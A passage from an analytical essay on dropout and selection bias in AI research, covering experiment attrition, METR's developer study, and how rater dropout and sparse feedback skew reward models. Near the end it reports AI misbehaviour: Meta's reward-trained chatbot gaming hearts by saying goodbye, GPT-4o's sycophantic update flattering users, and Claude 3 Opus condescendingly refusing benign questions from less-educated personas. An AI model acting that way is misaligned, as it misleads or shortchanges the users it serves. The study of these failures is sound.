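Dropout has also been low in tasks that involve more than reading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK had live conversations with chatbots that tried to change their minds on political issues. Across three studies with 76,977 participants, between 1.7% and 3.5% left after assignment and before giving their final opinion.

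Two features of the design probably kept these rates down. Participants had to pass a writing test before the researchers assigned them to an arm, so people who couldn't or wouldn't write a satisfactory answer were already gone. Participants also needed to exchange only two turns with the chatbot to earn the fixed fee, although the average conversation lasted seven. Someone who tired of the chatbot could stop talking to it, answer the remaining questions and still be paid. In the German experiment, someone equally unwilling to continue would have had a missing outcome.

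Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that dropout differed between their conditions, though with samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically detectable. Their main results stayed substantively the same when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

### Arguing, failed connections and talking aloud

A clearer case of uneven dropout appears in Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, who studied why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited American adults from CloudResearch Connect, another online marketplace. In the first of two experiments, 2.86% of participants dropped out and the rate did not differ significantly across eight versions of the conversation. The second experiment had three arms, and this time the rates did differ (p = 0.002):

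| Arm | Dropped out | Dropped out, leaving aside failed connections |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of AI argument against the participant's belief | 5.08% | 3.72% |
| One AI message against the belief | 0.82% | 0.83% |
| AI conversation on an unrelated topic | 2.40% | 0.98% |

The right-hand column leaves out 12 people who got no reply because their first request to the AI model failed. Eight of them dropped out, compared with 18 of the other 917 participants, so the failure was evidently a strong reason to leave. It also widened the gap between the arms, because none of these dropouts were in the single-message arm.

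The gap shrinks without these people but remains significant (p = 0.011). Conversation alone doesn't seem to explain it, because people who had multi-turn chats about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system rarely left. Perhaps some participants disliked hearing an AI contradict them, but this is only a guess based on 13 dropouts in one arm and two in the other. Costello and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that none of the 26 dropouts had changed their minds, and the treatment effects stayed large.

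As in Argentina, many more people were lost before the experiment than during it. The second experiment excluded 483 people for using a phone, because the chat didn't display reliably on one. The researchers also had an AI model score a short writing sample for coherence and screened out people with low scores. Both filters could plausibly have removed people with little schooling at a higher rate. The education question came after both filters, so the published comparisons can't show whether they did.

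Speaking to an AI demands more of participants than typing does. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the UK through Prolific and had them talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The control group recorded a brief audio statement of their own views. This was a good control task because people without a working microphone, or unwilling to record their voices, would have reason to leave every arm. The German control task did not match the demands of the AI task in this way.

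The final voice sample of 616 included 452 conversations with the AI, which leaves 164 people in the control group. If the researchers assigned people equally to the four arms and each arm lost the same share, we would expect 462 people in the AI arms and 154 in the control arm. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the AI arms probably didn't lose people at a very different rate from the control arm. The totals don't show how many people left or who they were.

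### Why the rates vary so much

The German experiment differs from the later ones in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Task in the AI arm | Main filter before assignment | Lost after assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| German policy task | Question a chatbot on an outside website and paste a link | An earlier survey | 51% |
| Argentine office exercise | Write a reply, with an optional assistant on the page | Computer required, high school finished | 36% |
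| American search study | Read and rate ready-made answers | None comparable | 2.6% (all arms) |
| British political conversations | Chat for at least two turns | Writing test | 1.7% to 3.5% (all arms) |
| Second conspiracy experiment | Argue with a chatbot for three rounds | Writing test, no phones | 5.1% |

Comparisons between the rows are only suggestive, because participants were not randomly assigned to a country (Germany or Argentina), a recruitment source (survey panel or marketplace) or a chat format (outside website or built-in chat). Some explanations still fit the results better than others.

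Building the assistant into the survey page may prevent the extra dropout that AI causes, because people don't have to go to another website, but it doesn't make a tedious task less tedious. The Argentine experiment had a built-in assistant and still lost a third of its participants. The arm without AI lost nearly as many, so the office exercise itself was probably why most of them left. A direct test would assign some people to a built-in chatbot and others to the same chatbot on its own website.

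The timing of the writing task may also matter. Participants in the British and conspiracy studies had to write something before they were assigned to an arm, while those in the Argentine study did their main piece of writing afterwards. People who hate writing will tend to leave either way, but they count as attrition only in the Argentine study. A low published dropout rate can therefore mean either that few people disliked the task or that most of those who did had left before assignment.

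How participants were recruited fits the pattern just as well. Both experiments with heavy dropout used survey panels, while those with very low dropout used online marketplaces, where many people regularly do long or odd tasks. Pay fits less well, since the Argentine study offered the largest reward and still lost a third of its sample. But that reward depended on performance, so participants who struggled with the exercise might have decided they couldn't earn it.

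The effect of familiarity with AI is harder to judge. In the American search study, 85% of participants had used generative AI, and few dropped out. The participants were also better educated than the public and had an easier task. Greater familiarity since 2023 may well have reduced avoidance of AI, but these experiments can't separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

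The published breakdowns make it even harder to tell whether education affects dropout. The Argentine paper gives the finishing rate for each education group in each arm, so readers can look for the German pattern. Li and Aral tested whether education predicted dropout, but only in the arm that lost the most people. Costello and colleagues recorded education before the treatment but reported dropout only by arm. Their second experiment had 26 dropouts, so a breakdown by education would have shown little anyway.

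The Argentine results are good evidence that an AI arm need not make less educated people drop out if they have finished high school, own a computer and can ignore the assistant. They are much weaker evidence against the German finding, which concerned people with less schooling who had to do a task on an outside website. None of these later experiments repeated that combination.

### Developers who would not work without AI

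An AI experiment can also lose the people who like AI most. There were hints of this in Argentina, where 31% of the people without the assistant left the task page despite being told not to, compared with 19% of those who had it. The researchers estimated that 13% of the group without the assistant stayed in the study but broke its rules by using AI, based on traces such as emojis, chatbot-style formatting and sudden jumps in word count. In another experiment, software developers could instead choose not to take part.

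The research group METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to update a well-known result (METR, 2026). In its first experiment, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their own programming tasks with AI tools than without them. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

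Both experiments randomised tasks rather than people. Developers described each task in advance, METR assigned it to be done with AI either allowed or forbidden, and the developers recorded how long it took. Every participant therefore had to accept doing about half of their submitted tasks without AI. By late 2025, more developers were unwilling to do that. METR was also paying $50 an hour, down from $150.

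The new estimates point towards a speedup, but both intervals include no effect:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who took part again | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI was helping. Some developers who expected the largest benefits refused to join or stay. Others took part, but 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

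Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment compares 80 hours with 72 and finds a saving of 10%. That figure is correct for the eight submitted tasks, but it understates the saving across the developer's whole workload, even if the randomisation works perfectly.

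Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is differential attrition of tasks rather than people. If developers tend to abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the study will underestimate both how long work takes without AI and how much AI helps. METR considered this less serious than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

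The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. A developer who would put up with slower work for $150 an hour might not do so for $50, so METR may have lost some people who would have joined at the old rate. METR concludes from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that lower pay probably contributed. Because expectations and pay changed together, METR can't tell from the data how much each one mattered.

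METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound, based on judgement rather than a calculation like Lee bounds. That judgement depends on developers being roughly right about which tasks AI speeds up, and METR's earlier study found that developers' estimates of the speedup could be quite unreliable. If developers merely find work without AI unpleasant, the tasks they withheld need not be those on which AI saves the most time. But they had several more months of practice by then, and they are unlikely to have imagined a difference as large as two hours versus 20. It seems more likely than not that METR's estimate is a lower bound, though the size of the missing speedup is unknown.

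Some timings were also unreliable, because developers who set an AI agent to work often did something else while they waited and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some also chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, or produced work of different quality with and without AI, which made time per task a poor measure of productivity.

METR thought the data still had some value. Selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias in the average. But the missing developers probably included the heaviest users of AI, whose productivity matters most for estimating how fast AI could accelerate its own development. METR expected the selection problem to grow as the tools improved.

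METR has considered several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept the rules. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding their own, but would lose the realism of the original design. METR could instead randomise developers, so that each used AI for all of their work or none of it. This would reduce withholding but increase refusals, because a developer who dislikes doing half of their work without AI would risk having to do all of it that way.

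## Whether education changes how people use and judge AI

Losing less educated people from a study biases an average only if education is related to what the study measures. This is why an excess of graduates did little harm to American polls in 2012. In AI research, less educated people might judge the same response differently, get different results from the same tool, or receive different answers from the model.

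The bias then depends on how far apart the education groups are. Suppose that half the people who enter a study are less educated, and that 74% of them quit, compared with 40% of the others. These rates are hypothetical, though the first is close to that of the least educated in the German AI arm. Of every 100 people who enter, 13 less educated and 30 more educated people finish, so the less educated share falls from 50% to about 30%. If those who finish are otherwise typical of their group, any average moves by about a fifth of the gap between the groups:

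bias ≈ 0.198 × (mean of the more educated − mean of the less educated)

A 5-point gap on a question would therefore shift the result by about 1 point, and a 40-point gap by about 8.

### What people want from an AI

People with advanced degrees seem to ask for somewhat different things from an AI than other people do. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers. Participants imagined instructing an AI how to behave and described, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show. A researcher recorded which values each answer mentioned.

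Participants with a graduate or professional degree mentioned truthfulness about 11 percentage points more often than other participants (regression coefficient 0.107) and prudence about 12 points more often (0.119). Prudence here includes admitting uncertainty, asking clarifying questions and considering several viewpoints. They mentioned politeness 11 points less often (−0.112) and friendliness or kindness 9 points less often. These differences are relatively large, since only 18% of all participants mentioned prudence and 22% mentioned politeness. Longer answers from people with these degrees can't alone explain the differences, because longer answers would have raised mentions of politeness too.

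The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no prior hypotheses and call their analysis exploratory. They used one regression to choose which traits to keep and then tested those traits on the same answers, which makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are. A second person who coded a tenth of the answers agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The answers also show what came to mind first, so someone who doesn't mention politeness may take it for granted.

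The comparison is also between people with advanced degrees and everyone else, so it is weak evidence about people who left school early. If the less and more educated halves of a study did differ by 11 points, the hypothetical dropout would raise the share asking for truthfulness by about 2 points.

People who ask for truthful answers also may not recognise them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of PRISM participants' conversations with AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases the participant preferred the response with the most mistakes.

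### Judging the same text

Education may matter more when raters judge whether something is correct than when they report how it comes across. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, tested both kinds of judgement. For part of their dataset, POPQUORN, 262 Americans each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. Compared with people who had stopped at high school, those with a graduate degree gave scores 0.05 points higher (p = 0.072) and those with a college degree gave scores 0.015 points lower (p = 0.51), after adjustment for age, gender and race. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both are much smaller than some of the differences by age and race.

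This doesn't rule out a modest effect. The regression accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being harsher than others. One person's 50 scores tend to resemble each other, so 13,036 ratings from 262 people contain much less information about education than the same number of independent ratings would. The regression could have missed a true difference of a tenth or two of a point. Even a difference of 0.2 points would move the average by only 0.04 points under the hypothetical dropout.

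In another task, 459 people read passages and highlighted the answers to questions, or indicated that there was no answer. On a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the correct answer, graduate degree holders scored 0.06 higher than people who had stopped at high school (p = 0.001). Checking a chatbot's claim against a source takes much the same skill, although these passages didn't come from a chatbot. A study that loses less educated raters might therefore get slightly more accurate factual ratings while becoming less representative. Pei and Jurgens matched their participants to the American population on sex, age and race but not on education. Their lowest education group had finished high school, so these results, like the PRISM answers, can't show how people with less schooling would respond.

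The clearest education gap in judgements of AI comes from urban India. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which people read transcripts from two medical chatbots and said which they preferred. Some participants found one chatbot, Verity, less useful because it refused to prescribe medication. They found the other, Max, more credible and easier to act on. Among the more educated participants, 64% preferred Verity, compared with only 28% of the less educated.

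Overall, 54% of participants preferred Max and 46% preferred Verity. With the hypothetical dropout rates, Verity's share among those who finished would be:

0.302 × 28% + 0.698 × 64% ≈ 53%

The majority would have switched to the other chatbot. The original majority was too small to be statistically significant, but a developer who picked the winner of the vote would now pick the other chatbot.

That choice isn't necessarily worse, because a chatbot that refuses to prescribe may well be safer, so losing the less educated participants might have steered the developer towards safer advice. The vote would still misrepresent what the target population wants. People with more schooling in Indian cities probably also differ in income and access to doctors, so schooling itself may not be why they preferred Verity, but the bias from dropout would be the same either way.

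Larger studies of preferences don't always measure education. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and America for HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models. Participants sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once and then said which they preferred. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

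Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. HUMAINE still shows that a participant's background can affect which model seems best, and that age mattered most among the three traits studied. Education was not one of those traits, so the study can't show whether age matters more than education. Older people in Germany were also more likely to avoid the AI task, so similar dropout could change a ranking even if education had no effect on preferences.

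General attitudes to AI may vary little with education among people with similar chatbot habits. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, who placed themselves on a scale from 0 (AI chatbots will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm). With regular chatbot use held constant, people with a degree scored 0.2 points higher than people without one, give or take about 2 points. Regular users scored 19 points higher than everyone else, so if the share of regular users were 10 percentage points higher among people with degrees, that alone would add about 2 points to the education gap. The unadjusted gap is the one that matters for dropout, because losing less-educated people from a study can also change its share of regular users.

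### Using the same tool

Education is associated with some uses of AI but not others. Enock and Margetts found that, among people who used chatbots at least weekly, those with a degree had 1.86 times the odds of using them for practical tasks such as writing and factual searches, and 1.45 times the odds of using them for planning. They found no clear difference by education in using them for emotional support, deep conversation or role-play. Dropout by education could therefore distort a study of how often people use chatbots for practical tasks without much affecting a study of AI companionship.

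Education also predicts how people phrase their requests. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025), 937 American adults from Prolific questioned ChatGPT about a topic such as climate change or artificial sweeteners. Only 179 (19.1%) used any of eight prompting strategies, such as giving background, asking for sources or specifying a style. More educated people and those who leaned Democratic used more of these strategies.

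This study also had missing data. Participants had to submit a link to their conversation, as in the German AI arm. Of the 937 conversations, 137 were inaccessible, for instance because of a broken link or disabled sharing, and 53 were off topic. Xue and colleagues analysed the remaining 747. The 179 people who used a strategy make up 24% of those, and nobody knows how many of the 190 excluded people used one. If less educated people had more trouble sharing the link, the study lost some of the people whose prompts it set out to compare.

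The differences in prompting may not matter much. The number of strategies a person used did not clearly predict the style, structure or citations of ChatGPT's responses. One type of strategy, making requests about content such as asking for sources, was associated with more complex language in the responses, and participants rated complex responses as lower in quality. More educated people made more of these requests, so their prompts might slightly lower the ratings they give. But this inference combines several modest associations, and the researchers did not measure whether better prompts produced more accurate answers.

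In Argentina, people with less education gained more from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports that access to the assistant raised scores on the office exercise by 1.242 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.834 among the more educated. A standard deviation here is the spread of scores among less educated participants without AI. The more educated scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without the assistant but only 0.139 higher with it, and the latter difference could be due to chance.

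Both groups sent the assistant almost three messages on average. The more educated people gave it more specific instructions, while the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its full text into their answer. Pasting may partly explain why the gap narrowed, because a copied answer depends less on the person's own writing.

If the two education groups are the same size, the average gain from AI is 1.038. Here is what researchers would find if people dropped out at the hypothetical rates of 74% and 40%:

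| Where people drop out | Estimated gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.038 |
| Both arms | 0.957 |
| AI arm only | 1.066 |
| Arm without AI only | 0.930 |

When most of the less-educated people drop out of both arms, the estimate of AI's effect is too low because these people gain the most from AI. When they drop out of only the AI arm, as most dropouts in Germany did, the estimate is slightly too high. The two education groups score almost the same with AI, so losing the less educated raises that arm's average by only 0.03. The same losses would raise the average of the arm without AI by 0.11, because the groups' scores are further apart there. Each of these errors is at most about a tenth of the true effect.

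Heavy dropout here changes the average little, but it leaves much less data on less educated people, who gain most. If 500 of them start and 130 finish, the margin of error on their results nearly doubles. The calculations also assume that the less educated people who stay gain as much as those who leave would have. If those who quit would have struggled with the assistant, the estimate could be much too high. The actual finishing rates in Argentina hardly differed by education or arm, so there is little reason to think this kind of dropout distorted the published effects.

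Less skilled people don't always gain the most. The Argentine researchers cite an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs business advice from an AI. The advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but it helped the stronger performers and hurt the weaker ones. If the weaker performers had dropped out, the advice would have appeared to help businesses in general.

### Whether models answer people differently

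Even if everyone used and judged AI in the same way, a model might give less educated people worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this at MIT with simulated users and three models that are now old (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B). They placed a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and compared each model's answers with those it gave without a biography. The less educated characters included Jimmy, who fixed cars in a small Texas town, and Alexei, who lived in a Russian village and spoke imperfect English.

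All three models answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately for the less educated characters. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign characters, compared with 3.61% when it was given no biography. It declined to tell one of these characters, Alexei, which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, and offered to talk about fishing or folk music instead. Without the biography, it answered that the bomb was nuclear. The researchers judged Claude's language condescending, patronising or mocking in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated characters.

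Low education alone did not increase refusals. Claude refused 3.01% of questions from less educated American characters, slightly fewer than when questions came without a biography. The other two models refused questions from less educated characters of either kind no more often than questions without a biography.

The biographies also differed in hobbies, jobs and writing style, any of which might have affected the answers. To isolate education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies that were nearly identical except for schooling. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

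| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama did worse with every biography than with none, but it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so any biography may have distracted this small model. Only Claude was less accurate for the less educated character in both pairs, and the drop was severe only for the Iranian.

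If half of a study's users were like one Iranian character and half were like the other, Claude's true accuracy would be about 82%, but after the hypothetical dropout it would appear to be about 87%. For the American pair, the error would be only half a percentage point. A refusal might also make a real user quit, as failed connections did in the second conspiracy experiment, and the study would then lose the evidence of the model's failure.

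It is unclear how far this applies to real users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that people don't usually introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may hold similar details. Jimmy and Alexei also both say they had little schooling and write in a way that suggests it, so their results can't separate the effect of stated education from that of writing style.

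*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a later test of race and nationality, suggests that models can react differently to a stated identity than to a dialect. It used two newer but fairly small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models refused more often when a prompt stated that the user was Black. When the instruction was instead in African American Vernacular English, refusals fell almost to zero, though the responses were more negative in tone. The study used one wording for each dialect, so a particular phrase could be responsible. If models react to education in a similar way, the MIT biographies would exaggerate how often real users get refused, because few people tell a model how much schooling they have had.

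Other recent tests show that models still respond to how people write and behave. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of non-native English, found that responses tend to match the prompt's organisation and range of vocabulary, so a poorly organised request for help with an email may produce a poorly organised draft. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested current models with simulated users on 132 customer-service tasks. The model Astra succeeded in 94.70% of conversations with self-doubting customers, but in only 71.97% when customers on the same tasks asked for reasons. These comparisons concern fluency and conversational habits, so it remains unclear whether current models give worse answers to less educated people.

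If models give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated, human feedback may be part of the cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that models may learn this behavior from those ratings. If so, keeping more of these raters in a study would make the ratings more representative but could also make the problem worse.

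## Preference ratings and user feedback

Raters with little schooling can influence a model, for better or worse, only if their ratings reach its developer. Developers collect ratings in two main ways. They put rating buttons in a product and train on whatever users volunteer, or they recruit people to a study and ask all of them to judge responses. Either way, people can go missing at three points:

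| | Buttons in a product | Rating study |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Never uses the product | Declines the invitation |
| Partway through | Leaves the conversation | Quits the study |
| At the question | Doesn't press a rating button | Skips the question |

Researchers running a study usually know who entered and can count those who quit. A company with rating buttons knows how many responses went unrated, but it can't tell from its data whether a user was satisfied and saw no need to rate or was disappointed and gave up.

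Non-users count as missing if the developer wants a model that suits the public, but not if it only wants to please its current users. Less-educated people can be heavily underrepresented among users before anyone rates anything. If the EU's most and least educated groups were the same size, the least educated would make up only 31% of their combined users at the rates of AI use that the European Commission reported for 2025.

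### Who rates, and how often

Users of AI products leave most responses unrated. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 software developers for nine weeks as they used Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of their conversations contained a rating.

Asking every user for a score gets more answers but still misses many people. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes the Alexa Prize, a contest for social chatbots in which users were asked at the end of the conversation how much they would like to speak with the bot again. Users left more than half of the conversations without giving a score. If bored users were the most likely to leave, the average score was too high.

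People who ignore the rating buttons often give their opinion in words, for instance by telling the chatbot that it has misunderstood. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) searched the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each of two public datasets and found such feedback in 454 conversations from one and 485 from the other. A developer could use these comments to hear from more people, but only from those who sent at least two messages. In about a third of Cider Chat conversations, the user sent only one.

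Some people may also find it hard to say what is wrong with an answer. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies four barriers to good feedback, including difficulty checking an answer and communicating the problem. These barriers are plausibly higher for people with less schooling, but that is a guess.

The most direct evidence on who rates AI responses comes from *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), which surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. The survey targeted people who had given feedback, so it can't show what share of all users do. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have pressed a thumbs button. Age, gender and training in AI made no clear difference. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, 27 said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason.

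Frequent users therefore have more influence, both because they see more responses they could rate and because they are more likely to rate any at all. The survey's published tables don't cover general schooling, so they can't show whether less educated users press the buttons less often. That appears to be unknown for the major chatbots.

### Learning from silence

A developer can train on missing ratings as well as the ratings users give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to its chatbot's messages. About 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers labelled those messages 1 and messages without a heart 0, and trained the reward model to predict the label.

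Scoring responses by how often users press the heart treats silence as a mild vote against the response. Suppose two kinds of answer each please half of users. People who like the first kind press the heart on 3 in 1,000 of the answers that please them, while people who like the second kind do so on 1 in 1,000. The first kind will collect three times as many hearts even though the two are equally popular.

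Meta's experiment shows how the habits of the few users who react can end up in a model. In a live test, the most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts, or roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100, but it also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users tend to give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model had partly learned when people press the heart rather than what they want. After training, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

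The same reward model gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely react well to being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these cases, with little success, and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem. The heaviest training also lowered the trained model's helpfulness score by 16%.

### From choices to scores

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives response A a score a and response B a score b, and assumes that

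probability that a rater picks A = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and only the difference between the scores matters. In training, the developer adjusts the scores to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. If many raters compare the same two responses, the best fit is

a − b = ln(share who picked A / share who picked B)

A reward model is a neural network that computes such a score from the text of the prompt and the response, so it can also score responses that nobody has rated. The standard form doesn't take the rater's identity as an input. If two groups disagree, its scores are a compromise that depends on how many people from each group took part.

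In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 40 are less educated, and 28 of them (70%) prefer a plain answer to a more technical one. Of the other 60, 24 (40%) prefer the plain answer. Overall, 52 of the 100 prefer it, so the plain answer scores higher by ln(52/48), or 0.08.

If half of the less educated raters drop out and those who remain are typical of their group, the plain answer gets 14 votes from the remaining 20 less educated raters and 24 from the other 60, or 38 out of 80 (47.5%). The score difference becomes ln(47.5/52.5), or −0.10. The reward model now scores the technical answer higher, although no rater has changed their mind and most users still prefer the plain one. Losing just over a quarter of the less educated raters would have been enough to reverse the result.

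Training can turn this small error into a large change in behaviour. A common method rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the chatbot starts out giving each answer half the time, then in theory the best it can do under this method is to give them in the ratio

plain : technical = e^((a − b)/β) : 1

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the full set of raters would produce a chatbot that gives the plain answer 69% of the time. After the dropout, it would do so only 27% of the time. A shift of 4.5 points in the vote has become a shift of 42 points in what users see. Real training mixes many prompts and several rewards, so the effect would be less tidy, but close votes are fragile for this reason.

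Dropout by education can reverse the result only if majorities of the two groups prefer different answers, as they did with the two medical chatbots in urban India. If 70% of the less educated and 60% of everyone else prefer the plain answer, it gets 64% of the full vote and 62.5% after the same dropout, so the score difference falls only from 0.58 to 0.51. No amount of dropout by education could reverse this result, because the plain answer's share would stay between 60% and 70%.

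These calculations assume that dropout depends only on education. If the less educated people who leave are those who most want plain answers, the errors grow, and the wrong option could win even if both education groups prefer the same one.

### Why a million ratings may not help

Companies with many users can collect enough ratings to remove most of the random noise, but the selection bias remains. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, explains how serious this can be.

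His formula follows from the one for dropout bias, Cov(p, y) / p̄. Replace each person's propensity p with what the person actually did, 1 for rating and 0 for not rating. The average of these values is f, the fraction of the population that rated, and their standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Written with a correlation in place of the covariance, the formula becomes

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

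where ρ is the correlation between rating and opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population.

Suppose that a million of a chatbot's 100 million users each rate one comparison, so f is 0.01, and that opinion is evenly split, which makes σ 0.5. A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible. It would arise if users who prefer one answer rated 1.05% of the time and users who prefer the other rated 0.95% of the time. But the error is

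0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

So the million volunteered ratings are about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. The usual margin of error for a million ratings is about 0.1 points, which makes them look much more accurate than that. In the earlier example, an error of 2.5 points in the wrong direction would turn the true 52% into 49.5%, and the small margin of error would make this wrong result look certain to the developer.

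Collecting ratings from ten million of the same 100 million users would reduce the error to 0.75 points if the correlation stayed the same. But if the number of users also grew tenfold, to a billion, the error would still be 2.5 points. The error depends on the fraction of users who rate and on how closely their choice to rate is related to their opinion.

The figure of 0.005 has some basis in real data. Meng estimated a correlation of about -0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump. The correlation in chatbot feedback could be larger or smaller, and it could vary by question. Measuring it would require knowing the opinions of people who didn't give ratings.

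### A public site for comparing chatbots

The French government runs compar:IA, a site where anyone can type a prompt, see two anonymous models answer side by side, and vote for the better one. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. The site publishes the votes for others to train models on, and ranks the models it compares using Bradley-Terry scores.

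Its visitors vote far more often than Cider Chat's users did. One conversation can contain several prompts, so if each vote covers one conversation, people voted in at least about two fifths of conversations. One likely reason is that visitors come to compare models and learn the two models' names only after giving feedback.

The site keeps dropout low partly by letting visitors vote without creating an account or saying anything about themselves, which probably helps people who would be put off by a form. But because the site doesn't record their age, job or education, nobody can weight the votes to match the French population or check whether education groups disagree. Termignon and colleagues say that users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that the rankings are indicative rather than definitive. They are considering optional questions about users, though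 people who answer may differ from those who don't.

The mix of voters may also be changing. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and more than 1.5 million students are expected to use the site through it in 2026. If one in ten of them cast one vote, they would add 150,000 votes to the 250,000. A model could then rise or fall in the ranking because more students were voting, even if the models and people's opinions stayed the same.

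Before publishing the data, the site removes the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal information, along with their votes. This is sensible, but it is more likely to remove votes from people who asked about their own lives than from people who asked about science homework. The site also warns users that it may publish their prompts, so many probably avoid asking about work or private problems.

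### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, days after releasing it.

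The GPT‑4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

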